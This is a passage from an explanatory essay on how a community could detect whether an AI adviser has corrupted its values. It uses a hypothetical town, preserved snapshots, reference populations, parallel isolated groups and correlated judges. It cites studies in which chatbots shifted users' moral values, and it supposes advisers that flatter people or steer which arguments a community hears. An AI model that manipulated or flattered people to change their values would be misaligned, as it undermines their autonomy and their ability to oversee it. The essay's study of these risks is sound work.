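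The second sign could be useful in the town. If the preserved resident had wanted children never to be recorded in their bedrooms, she could recognise a breach without knowing much about life in the thirtieth year. But Finnveden and colleagues also suggest having AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed copy object. A long enough search could probably find such a summary for almost any change. For example, a slaveholder could accurately be told of abolition that "the government took your grandchildren's property without their consent".

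Using a series of judges doesn't avoid the difficulty either. The town might brief twenty copies of the resident, telling each a little more than the last, and have each copy check the next. If every copy approves of the next, the town has built another rolling baseline, which moves with each briefing instead of each day. To avoid this, the least-informed copy would have to question the best-informed one directly.

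Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for reading an AI system's internal workings might let a supervisor detect a change in the system's values without hearing the argument that caused it. This would protect her from a corrupting argument, but she couldn't tell whether the argument was good. An institution that feared drift enough could ban any argument found to change the system's values. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even incoherent values could survive this way, because the institution would have stopped making progress in philosophy.

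Philosophers who define a person's good as whatever a fully informed version of that person would advise have faced a similar problem. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses objections by the philosopher David Sobel, including that living one life may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The fully informed self could forget each life before starting the next, but would have to remember them all to compare them. Using a fresh copy of the preserved resident for each life could avoid the need to forget. One copy could spend a year in the town with the adviser and another a year without it, but neither would know both lives, and a third copy given both sets of memories might no longer judge as the original would.

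### If the snapshot was already corrupt

A first-year snapshot can be corrupt by the standard of ideal reflection or moral truth, but not by the standard of the town's first-year values, because it is that standard. If it is corrupt, keeping the judge unchanged also preserves her faults. The company that fixed its adviser to a late snapshot would have had this problem, and a preserved person could have it too.

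Suppose the town didn't preserve anyone until the fifteenth year, when the average had fallen to 60. The resident it preserved, who also answers 60, would be 20 points from the present 40 and 20 points from the original 80. If she objects to whatever is far from her own view, she will resist a return to 80 as strongly as she resists the fall to 40. She can't report the first 20-point fall as a loss, because 60 seems normal to her.

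An earlier self with some corrupt values could still be useful for judging other questions. A slaveholder from 1800 would be a terrible judge of abolition but a reasonable judge of whether people in 2000 still loved their children. To use an earlier self this way, someone has to decide roughly which of its values to distrust, and they need a standard other than those values to do so.

Error-correcting codes can keep a stored mind free of accidental changes for a very long time, and copies in many places would protect it against fire and flood. But like the survey archive, even an intact snapshot depends on the people who use it. Residents who have talked to the adviser for years would decide whether to wake the judge, what to tell her in the briefing, and what to do about her answer.

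## People left unenhanced or unexposed as a reference group

A resident preserved since the first year has missed thirty years of history as well as thirty years with the adviser. If something in the thirtieth year shocks her, the adviser may have caused it, but so could a war, a new religion or housing prices. People in a neighbouring town without the adviser have lived through the same thirty years, so comparing the two towns can help separate the adviser's effects from those of other events.

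A *reference population* is a group of people kept away from an influence so that researchers can compare others with them. For an AI adviser, the group is people who haven't used it. For *enhancement*, the use of drugs, genetic changes or implants to raise healthy abilities above their usual level, the group is people whose minds haven't been enhanced. Unexposed people can probably understand the lives of exposed people, but they are hard to keep unexposed. Unenhanced people may be easier to set apart but much less able to understand the enhanced lives they are judging.

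Researchers can measure the reference group's values to estimate what would have happened without the influence. They can also ask its members to judge the change, as they would ask the visitor.

### Two towns

Suppose a second town resembles the first but never adopts the adviser. Both towns rate privacy at 80 in the first year. By the thirtieth year, the first town has fallen to 40 and the second to 70. Something other than the adviser has lowered the second town's rating by 10 points, and it would probably have done the same in the first town. The effect of the adviser is therefore

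(40 − 80) − (70 − 80) = −40 + 10 = −30.

Economists call this method *difference in differences*. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) uses it to compare how feelings of attachment to AI changed among active users and in a baseline group.

The second town also gives a better baseline for Kanwal and Tran's budget for influence. The earlier calculation assumed that the rating would have stayed at 80 without the adviser, so the yearly distances added up to 620. If the rating would have drifted steadily down to 70, the distances add up to 465, and the distance first exceeds 10 points in the eleventh year instead of the eighth.

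This comparison assumes that the adviser hasn't influenced the second town. But people there may have cousins in the first town, or read newspapers whose reporters consult the adviser. If a quarter of the 30-point effect reaches the second town, that town loses another 7.5 points and ends at 62.5. The first town has then fallen by 40 points and the second by 17.5, so the estimated effect shrinks to 22.5. Anyone who knew what fraction had reached the second town could correct for it, since 22.5 / 0.75 = 30, but the fraction can't be worked out from the ratings alone. If the whole effect reaches the second town, both towns end at 40 and the estimated effect is zero.

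The second town might also react against the first. If its rating stayed at 80 because its people found their neighbours' lives alarming, anyone comparing the towns would blame the adviser for all 40 points.

Another assumption is that the two towns would have changed by the same amount without the adviser. Records from earlier decades can support this if the towns' ratings rose and fell together, though a later event such as a factory closure in one town could still make them diverge. Comparing many pairs of towns would reduce the effect of such events. People in both towns must also use the rating scale in the same way, which King and colleagues' vignettes could help to check.

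People moving between the towns can create an apparent effect even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose each town has 1,000 people, and 100 who rate privacy at 100 leave the first town to get away from the adviser. They swap homes with 100 people from the second town who rate it at 60. The first town's average falls by 4 points and the second's rises by 4, so the comparison shows an effect of 8 points.

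### An effect is not yet a corruption

Even if the adviser did lower the rating by 30 points, the change might have been a good one. A town with a school would also come to differ from a town without one, and few people would conclude that the school had corrupted its pupils.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They would tell these apart by considering what people want their preferences to be and how they want those preferences to form. A resident might be glad to worry less about privacy but object to the flattery that caused this. The 30 points don't reveal either attitude.

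The second town's rating of 70 may not be healthy either. Judged by first-year values, that town has also lost 10 points, and an influence that reached both towns could have corrupted both. Under Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts reward, an adviser is designed to serve the values people would have had without it, so it would still aim for 70.

### Experiments with and without AI

Researchers have begun making such comparisons over minutes and weeks. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second of three rounds, some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The control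 group instead read a fixed list of considerations from the same three models.

After talking to a chatbot, participants gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the control group did. The differences were between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. These differences had shrunk to nearly zero by the next round, in which nobody used AI. Participants' opinions of the chatbots didn't predict how far their values moved.

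The control group had also read AI-written text, so any shift caused by the text itself would have appeared in both groups, and comparing them would not have revealed it. The experiment also can't show what happens to someone who consults a chatbot every day and might never go long enough without it for the effect to fade.

Some effects last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change the rating and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot pushed ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up.

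When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 at the later check. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out another explanation for the shifts, that people who had happened to give extreme first answers would have moved towards the middle anyway. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so their impressions would have been a poor guide to which one had influenced them.

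Larger groups make it possible to detect smaller effects. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The daily conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 people took part and that those assigned to the conversations enjoyed them. A company that had asked only whether people enjoyed the conversations would have missed the harm.

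The comparison group in this experiment revealed an effect on loneliness that users' approval would have hidden. Loneliness isn't a value, so the experiment doesn't show value change. The control group could still use AI as before, so the results measure the effect of extra use, and a group with no AI might have differed more.

### Finding people who are still unexposed

A reference group of unenhanced or unexposed people is getting harder to find. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tried to repeat an experiment on programmers. In the original experiment, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. For the new experiment, which began that August, METR recruited 57 programmers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one.

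More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some off. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

The new data suggested that AI now saved time, by 18 per cent for programmers from the first experiment and 4 per cent for new recruits, but neither result clearly ruled out zero saving. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the data. Similarly, the residents least willing to give up the adviser may be the ones it has changed most, so a study of the town's values that left them out could underestimate the adviser's effect.

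Some communities avoid new technologies for their own reasons. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, decide locally which technologies to accept, and often consider how a device affects family and community life before allowing it. Many districts have kept telephones out of the home but permitted a shared one outside. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, points out that some societies can watch others that are further along in a change, but the first society to change cannot.

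The Amish would make an imperfect reference population for the town. Difference in differences compares changes, so the two groups can start from different levels. But the method fails if their values would have developed differently anyway, which seems likely with a community organised around keeping its distance from outside fashions.

A community of volunteers also changes as people leave it. Adults can agree to live without the adviser, but their children haven't agreed to it. Forbidding the children to leave when they grow up would mean holding them for the sake of an experiment. If they may leave, those most attracted to the adviser will probably go, and the people who remain will become less and less typical.

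Researchers can limit the damage by counting everyone in the town where they started, whatever they do later, but this weakens the comparison. Suppose a quarter of the second town's people take up the adviser and drop to 40, while the rest stay at 70. The town's average is then 62.5, the same as when a quarter of the effect leaked to everybody.

A lottery between towns would prevent self-selection, but the losing town might have to go without good medical and legal advice for thirty years. Its people might agree more readily if they could have the adviser after ten. But if the towns move apart by one point a year, researchers would then see only 10 of the 30 points. They could recruit a new unexposed town every ten years, but each would have developed in a world the adviser had already changed, so the comparison would become another rolling baseline.

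### Judging enhanced people

Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that people should look for genetic or other biological ways to make themselves more moral. Human moral psychology developed in small societies with simple tools, but a growing number of people can now cause enormous harm. Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education alone can improve people enough, and they would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

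Critics point out that if people are too morally flawed to handle their own technology, those same people would have to design the moral enhancement, test it and decide who gets it. This doesn't make the project impossible. A short-sighted optician can make good glasses because she can check them against an eye chart, but there is no agreed test for moral improvement.

Persson and Savulescu say that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people today. If so, suitable judges already exist among unenhanced people. But somebody has to pick them, and people with poor moral judgment might choose whoever flatters them.

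An unenhanced group could still catch some mistakes. The philosopher John Harris, whom Persson and Savulescu are answering, worries that biological treatment might weaken the ties between relatives. A comparison with unenhanced parents could show whether enhanced parents had become less attached to their own children, though the enhanced parents might reply that they had become fairer to other people's children.

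In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, alien duplicates replace people in their sleep, keeping their memories but losing their emotions, and assure the remaining humans that life is better this way. Agar (2018), in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, argues that people should not welcome such a change even if they are convinced they would enjoy life as aliens. Someone considering a transformation may give priority to her current attitudes over those she expects to have afterwards. On this view, the judgments of people who haven't changed deserve special weight.

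Agar therefore accepts moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement. In the distinction Blackford quotes from him, moderate enhancement stays within or close to what human beings can do now, and radical enhancement goes far beyond it. Blackford agrees that people have little choice but to decide by their present values, though he adds that those values often include some openness to change.

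*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) offers a way round Agar's limit. Each generation would make only a moderate improvement and live with it until it became normal, before the next generation made another. To spare any individual a drastic change, children would receive some of the accumulated improvements before birth or in early childhood. If each generation raised an ability by 5 per cent, the ability would more than double in fifteen generations. The baseline would shift with each generation, and no one living through the process would remember the start. A group that had stayed unenhanced could see how much the others had changed.

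### The reversal test

Unenhanced people may themselves be biased towards things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than the others. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had and 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's arrangement; for those with unreliable service, the figures were 58.3 and 5.8 per cent.

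Bostrom and Ord's *reversal test* is a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence is asked whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. If she can't, she may be favouring the status quo.

She might have a good explanation. Evolution may have produced the best ratio of heart size to body size, for example, and switching a country to metric units may be more trouble than it is worth. The risks of a change might outweigh its benefits, or it might turn existing people into different people instead of benefiting them. Bostrom and Ord find each of these defences inadequate for intelligence. They also concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range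 than a narrow one.

Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* takes account of the drawbacks of change. In their example, a poison in the water threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave them more intelligent than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the treatment even if there had never been any poison. The people making both decisions have ordinary intelligence, so the argument doesn't depend on the approval of anyone already enhanced.

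The test is harder to apply to values. Suppose people in the second town, who rate privacy at 70, think that 40 is careless and 90 is obsessive. Under the test, they would have to explain why 70 is best. But people usually think they care about privacy to about the right degree, so their answer needn't be a mistake. People in the first town will likewise think 40 is about right. The two towns' judgments of each other, like the electricity customers' choices, may therefore show little more than how much each town already values privacy.

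### What the reference group can understand

The second town's people could spend a week in the first town and learn a good deal. Enhanced people might be much harder for the unenhanced to understand. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could hardly have foreseen medicine and could not have imagined literature. Bostrom and Ord use the story to argue for enhancement, but it also suggests that the tribe's rejection of modern life would have been poor evidence against it.

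Enhanced and unenhanced people can each be ignorant of what the other's life is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that neither people who have always been able to hear nor people who have always been deaf can appreciate what the other's experience is like. Someone enhanced before birth, as in Brennan's proposal, might be just as unable to appreciate an ordinary life. Adults who chose enhancement would remember both kinds of life, but they would already have changed.

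An unenhanced group could still judge some things from outside, such as whether enhanced people keep their promises. It might be much worse at judging their reasons. Brennan describes Agar's worry that unenhanced scientists would have to accept the authority of enhanced science without understanding its conclusions. If enhanced people gave a moral argument that was equally hard to follow, the unenhanced group could trust or reject it but couldn't check it.

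Agar also fears that enhanced people might come to believe they have a higher moral status and treat everyone else roughly as people now treat animals. An unenhanced reference group would then depend on the goodwill of the people it was supposed to judge.

### A human community that changes slowly

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a future in which ordinary people would be more than a comparison group. AI systems would make money, fight wars and keep people safe, while a community of recognisable human beings went on talking, raising children and gradually revising its norms. People might be able to make themselves much cleverer, but would do so slowly. Christiano sees this community as the main thread of the human story, and expects it to decide what eventually happens to the rest.

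If people were enhanced in small steps, and judges approved each step before anyone went further, no one would have to judge minds far beyond their own. The judges would also have time between steps to do moral and political philosophy. But the baseline would move with each step, so the community would still need a fixed record or an unchanged group to measure how much it had changed overall.

Christiano sees another drawback to sheltering people from competition. At present, a community with badly mistaken ideas tends to lose ground to others that understand the world better. A sheltered community could stay mistaken for much longer. He also expects persuasion to be a problem, because people need to hear one another's arguments to learn, but those conversations also let them manipulate each other.

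AI systems would have to help maintain the shelter, since the people inside might be unable to understand much of what happened outside. If those systems chose which outside arguments the community heard, they could influence its values as much as the adviser influenced the town's, even if nobody in the community asked them for advice.

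## Separate groups reflecting in parallel

A sheltered community could go wrong even without outside influence, and its members would have no one to compare themselves with. Several communities that started with the same values and then lost touch could at least compare themselves with one another. A *reflection process* is the thinking, learning and discussion by which a person or group revises its values. Running several of these processes separately is a little like having several clerks add up the same column of figures without seeing one another's totals. If one clerk makes a mistake, his total will differ from the rest.

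Suppose that in the first year the town had randomly divided its residents into ten groups, each with an average privacy rating of 80, and sent them to ten islands for thirty years. The evidence comes from comparing how the groups change, and unlike a reference population, they don't have to avoid any particular influence.

### Splitting up and coming back

Christiano has suggested this kind of separation, mainly to protect against manipulation. If two parties, Alice and Bob, keep talking, each has a motive to become smarter quickly to manipulate the other. They could instead deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, before reconvening. They might still have some dealings in the meantime, but they couldn't really learn from each other.

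Christiano worries that when Alice and Bob reunite, either may have decided during the separation to treat the other as an opponent. If Bob returns with a surprising argument, Alice has to wonder whether he believes it or has spent thirty years designing it to persuade her. Christiano mentions some exotic ways to rebuild trust. They could show each other details of their histories, or each could join a new community created for this purpose, with origins that both sides trust. He expects the process to be messy. Studying Bob's history might also expose Alice to whatever changed Bob.

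The islands could reduce this risk by exchanging conclusions before arguments. Each island could first send only its privacy rating, in a sealed envelope. The ratings alone would not be very persuasive, but the islands could compare all ten to see how far they had diverged, then decide whether to listen to one another's reasons.

### What the ten numbers can reveal

Each island's rating after thirty years can be written as

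rating = 80 + c + d,

where c is the change that all ten islands made and d is the change peculiar to that island. Subtracting one island's rating from another's removes both the 80 and the c, and leaves only the difference between their two values of d. So a comparison can reveal faults that some islands picked up on the way. It can't reveal whether the original 80 was right, or whether the change they all made was an improvement.

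If all ten islands report about 40, the fall didn't depend on anything peculiar to one island. The islanders might all have found the same good argument or inherited the same fault. For example, if the first-year residents gave no thought to the privacy of servants, they would have taken that blind spot to every island, and agreement about servants across all ten would be no more evidence than the view of one.

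An inherited weakness is easier to find than an inherited error, provided conditions differ between the islands. If people on all ten islands are easily flattered but only three islands have an adviser that flatters them, values on those three will diverge from the rest. Comparing the islands then reveals the weakness they all share. It would stay hidden if every island had a copy of the same adviser.

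The islands also have to stay apart long enough for their agreement to be informative. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay MacAskill co-wrote, compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together, whichever way each went, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. The essay uses this comparison to explain why people's present moral agreement is a poor guide to where they would end up after reflection. By the same reasoning, islands that compared notes after a week would learn almost nothing from agreeing.

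If each island's rating moved one point up or down at random every year, two islands would typically be about 8 points apart after thirty years (√60 ≈ 7.7). If all ten were within a point of one another, random movement would be a poor explanation. Something else, such as a good argument, a shared weakness or secret radio contact, would have kept the ratings steady or moved them in the same direction.

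### How many judges ten groups are worth

Agreement supports a conclusion only as far as the groups' errors are independent. The usual way to put a number on this comes from a 1985 analysis by Clemen and Winkler, which Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, set out. Let each group's verdict miss the right answer by some error, let v be the variance of that error (a measure of its typical size), and let r be the correlation between any two groups' errors. If r is 0, one group's mistake reveals nothing about another's. If r is 1, they always err together. The error of the average verdict of n groups then has a variance of

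v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With m fully independent groups, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the n groups are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten groups with r at 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 judges. A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more can never bring the total above 2, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. If the ten groups were different enough to bring r down to 0.1, they would be worth about 5.3. A town with a limited budget should therefore spend it on making the groups less alike before paying for more.

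Correlations of this size seem to be common. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies, the figure was between 0.76 and 0.79 for medical experts and between 0.82 and 0.96 for economic models. These correlations are between forecasts and probably overstate the correlation between errors, because two good forecasters also agree when both are right. Experts have similar opinions because they have seen the same data, had similar training and used similar methods, and ten islands with copies of the same library would share much of this.

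*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, or 5.1 per cent. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. About half of the errors in these unanimous failures came from overusing the label "contradiction".

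Measuring r this way requires an answer key, which nobody has for privacy. The islands could test themselves on questions with known answers, such as how many burglaries had occurred, but groups that make separate mistakes about burglaries might still make the same mistake about privacy.

### When everyone agrees

Even a small chance of an inherited fault limits what agreement can show. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset. Each island has an independent 20 per cent chance of getting it wrong, and an inherited fault has a 5 per cent chance of making every island get it wrong. If all the islands give the same answer, the chance that they are wrong is as follows:

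| Islands, all agreeing | Chance they are wrong with no inherited fault | Chance they are wrong if an inherited fault is 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 33% |

Agreement among three groups is more reassuring than the verdict of one, but agreement among ten is less reassuring than agreement among three. If ten groups each err independently a fifth of the time, all ten would be right only about one time in nine, whereas an inherited fault would make them unanimous every time. With these numbers, eight or nine groups agreeing would be much better evidence than all ten, because the inherited fault would have left no dissenters.

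How the separate groups came to agree also matters. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* considers what moral convergence can show about whether morality is objective, and requires that people converged for rational reasons. Pressure can also produce agreement. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

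Forethought offers three explanations of this kind for the wider spread of liberal values. The spread may have been one large wave where a different one could easily have happened instead, an effect of industrial economies, or a result of countries needing to trade and avoid war. Under any of these explanations, the spread would not be good evidence that the values are correct.

Separation would remove the pressure to conform, at least between islands. The results would be even more informative if each island wrote down its reasons before learning what the others had concluded. If ten islands reached 40 by different arguments, that conclusion would have better support than if they had all relied on the same one, since a single flaw would be less likely to undermine all ten. The records wouldn't be conclusive, because people can invent reasons for a view they already hold.

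### Copies briefed in different ways

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution that has stored its original judge could wake many copies of it, give each a different summary of the case, and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. The copies would then discuss the right decision. For drift that is "effectively random", the paper proposes that many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge independently and take a majority vote.

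The vote works well against random drift. If each of eleven copies has an independent 20 per cent chance of drifting to the wrong answer, the chance that a majority do is only about 1 per cent. If a flaw in the briefing makes them all drift together, the chance of a wrong majority is still 20 per cent. The copies would also have to vote before their discussion, since one persuasive copy could otherwise win over the others and make their votes nearly worthless as separate evidence.

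A vote among the copies does not protect against a systematic effect of the order in which they hear things. The town might tell copies of its preserved first-year resident three facts: burglaries have almost stopped, the adviser flatters people, and the adviser records children in their bedrooms. Three facts can come in six orders, so the town wakes six copies, one for each order. The two that hear about the children first disapprove of the town, and the other four approve. The vote is four to two in favour, but it would have gone the other way if the town had told most of the copies about the children first, so the town has learned that the resident's verdict depends on the order of the briefing.

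Copies of one mind are also likely to share mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judges, each a combination of an AI model and instructions, on labelling products for online shops. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of related models and 0.34 between families, and all 21 together were worth about 2.6 independent judges. Giving a model new instructions therefore added little compared with using a model from another family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two models whose training differed only in its random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The average between different models was 0.24. If a new briefing changes a preserved resident about as much as new instructions change a model, a hundred copies of her may be worth only two or three independent judges.

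Sometimes the copies will keep disagreeing however long they talk. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if the institution must act anyway, it could choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best. The town might stop the recording in bedrooms and leave everything else alone. This is sensible when a safe option exists, but the copies could disagree about which option is safe.

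### How much contact to allow

Complete separation has a serious drawback, because the groups can't correct one another's mistakes or share discoveries. Philosophers of science have used simulations to study how much contact researchers should have with one another. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives a small example of how contact can do harm. Four medical researchers have an old treatment they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that seems best, so only the last two try the new one.

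Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly badly. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When the four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence that the new treatment is better drops from 0.66 to 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment, and since using it produces no information about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had known only her own result, her confidence would have dropped to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

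Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers formed a ring in which each saw only two neighbours' results, and in others everyone saw all the results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. A second model, from 2010, gave the researchers a wider range of possible beliefs and had a similar outcome. In it, stubborn researchers could also keep a community from giving up too early, though a community that was both stubborn and poorly connected might never agree.

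Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and about thirty years passed before evidence for it reappeared in print.

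Something similar could happen with values. Once every island records conversations in every room, nobody can find out what life is like without recording. If one island keeps the old custom of not recording because it hasn't heard the arguments against it, people from elsewhere can still visit and see how life there differs from their own.

The benefit of isolation is fairly fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations across a wider range of settings. In the original, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. Larger communities gained little from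 isolation even on the original problem. With 100 researchers, the ring always found the better treatment and the fully connected group did so 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group only 20.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting contact helps only when learning is hard because the options are nearly equal, the researchers are few or each round brings little data. Moral questions may well be hard in this way. But the simulated researchers eventually see how many patients recover, while the islands have no comparable results for checking whether they value privacy correctly. Rosenstock and colleagues also warn that such models match real communities only loosely. They cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members are only trying to win the others over, and better-connected communities did better in that model. An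 island under a manipulator's influence might also need to hear from people elsewhere.

Occasional contact between groups may be a reasonable compromise. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which people worked on a problem in groups. Those who could always see one another's answers explored too little. Groups did best when members saw the others' solutions every third round, so that they searched on their own in between and still copied good ideas. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many helpful arrangements work by preserving a variety of solutions for a while before the group settles on one. The separate groups might meet every ten years, though each meeting would make their later agreement weaker evidence.

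### When the groups disagree

If the ratings from nine islands fall between 70 and 80 and the tenth island's rating is 20, the obvious step is to find out what happened on the tenth. The difference doesn't show that the tenth island is wrong, because a lone dissenter can be right. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

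The disagreement means different things under different standards. If there is a moral truth about privacy, two islands with conflicting ratings can't both be right. If the standard is the town's first-year values, each island's result has to be checked against the first-year records, and several might pass or all might fail. If the standard is how the values changed, islands with different ratings could all have changed legitimately, as long as nobody deceived or pressured them.

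If values come from ideal reflection, separate groups could reflect carefully and still reach different values without any of them making a mistake. Forethought argues that this is likely if there are no objective moral facts. People have to decide how much to trust intuition over simple principles and how far they are willing to move from their starting views, and facts and logic don't determine these choices. Even two groups that wanted as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are happiest. If there are objective moral facts, Forethought thinks people would be more likely to reach the same beliefs but might not care to act on them.

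Islands that read the same library in different orders could diverge too. A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* expects even slight variants of one reflection process to produce vehement disagreement, but thinks values can develop in several legitimate ways and some illegitimate ones. Reflection should probably lead people to reject slavery and stay out of cults, but it may not matter exactly how libertarian they become. On this view, the islands could accept a range of ratings for privacy and worry only about an island outside it. They would still have to agree on the range, and an island that rates privacy at 20 would probably set it differently from one that rates it at 80.

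Somebody also has to decide what to do about the differences. If each island had one vote, the result would depend on how the town had divided people up, since splitting one island in two would give its view a second vote. A vote by population would favour islands whose values encouraged large families. An arbiter from any island would judge by that island's values.

If the islands can trade, they might not have to decide who is right. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts recycling in return for Annie giving up littering, and both think the world has improved. An island that hated recording could pay another island to keep recording out of its schools. But a corrupted island could bargain as well as any other, so trade would settle how the islands live together without detecting corruption.

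Trade also favours whoever has more to offer. Christiano points out that Alice and Bob might have promised to treat each other with respect before either knew who would end up more powerful, but that they lose this chance once they know. The islands would therefore do best to agree in the first year on how to settle their differences in the thirtieth. But the people making that agreement wouldn't know what the islands would go on to learn, and an island that had grown powerful could cite its thirty years of reflection as a reason to break it.

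## Cultural diversity kept on purpose

People on all ten islands would have inherited the first-year residents' blind spots, such as their neglect of servants' privacy. A visitor from a country without servants might ask about this neglect on her first day. So people from cultures with long separate histories can catch some mistakes that separated groups of townspeople would miss.

Neighbouring cultures can help a corrupted town in two ways. Their members haven't absorbed the town's corruption, so they can criticise it. The cultures can also replace the town's way of life if it fails, either because its people copy a neighbour's or because the neighbours outgrow the town and take its place. Criticism works only if somebody in the town listens, while replacement can work even if nobody ever recognises the corruption. That makes replacement appealing when all the judges have changed. But cultures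 also succeed and fail for reasons that have little to do with whether their values are good.

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument for having critics of this kind. Mill held that because people make mistakes, they need to see different ways of life as well as hear different opinions. He wanted people to be free to try *experiments in living*, so that others could judge a way of life by how it turned out.

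The town could try several such arrangements at once. One street might let the adviser speak only when asked a question, another might share a single adviser in the library, and a third might publish everything people tell the adviser. Comparing the streets could show which ways of using the adviser do harm, which the town couldn't learn from a group kept away from it altogether. Everyone could learn from the results, but the people on each street would bear the risk, so the town might get too few volunteers unless it paid them.

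People who watch an experiment still judge it by their own values. Residents who think of privacy as nervousness may assume that people on a street with drawn curtains are nervous. The experiments would be more useful on questions where the residents' standards haven't changed, such as whether the children on each street sleep well.

Mill also warned that people soon become unable to imagine a different way of life once they stop seeing one. If he was right, the town should protect its odd households before it knows how they will be useful, because by the thirtieth year residents might not realise there had ever been an alternative.

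### A morally exploratory world

MacAskill applies similar reasoning to the whole world in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He would rather remove the risk of value lock-in altogether, but if some lock-in is coming anyway, he wants the values to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). In *Better Futures* (2025), he uses the word *viatopia* for a state from which society can guide itself towards a very good future without knowing in advance what that future is. He thinks it would probably include many moral views flourishing side by side, with many possible futures still open.

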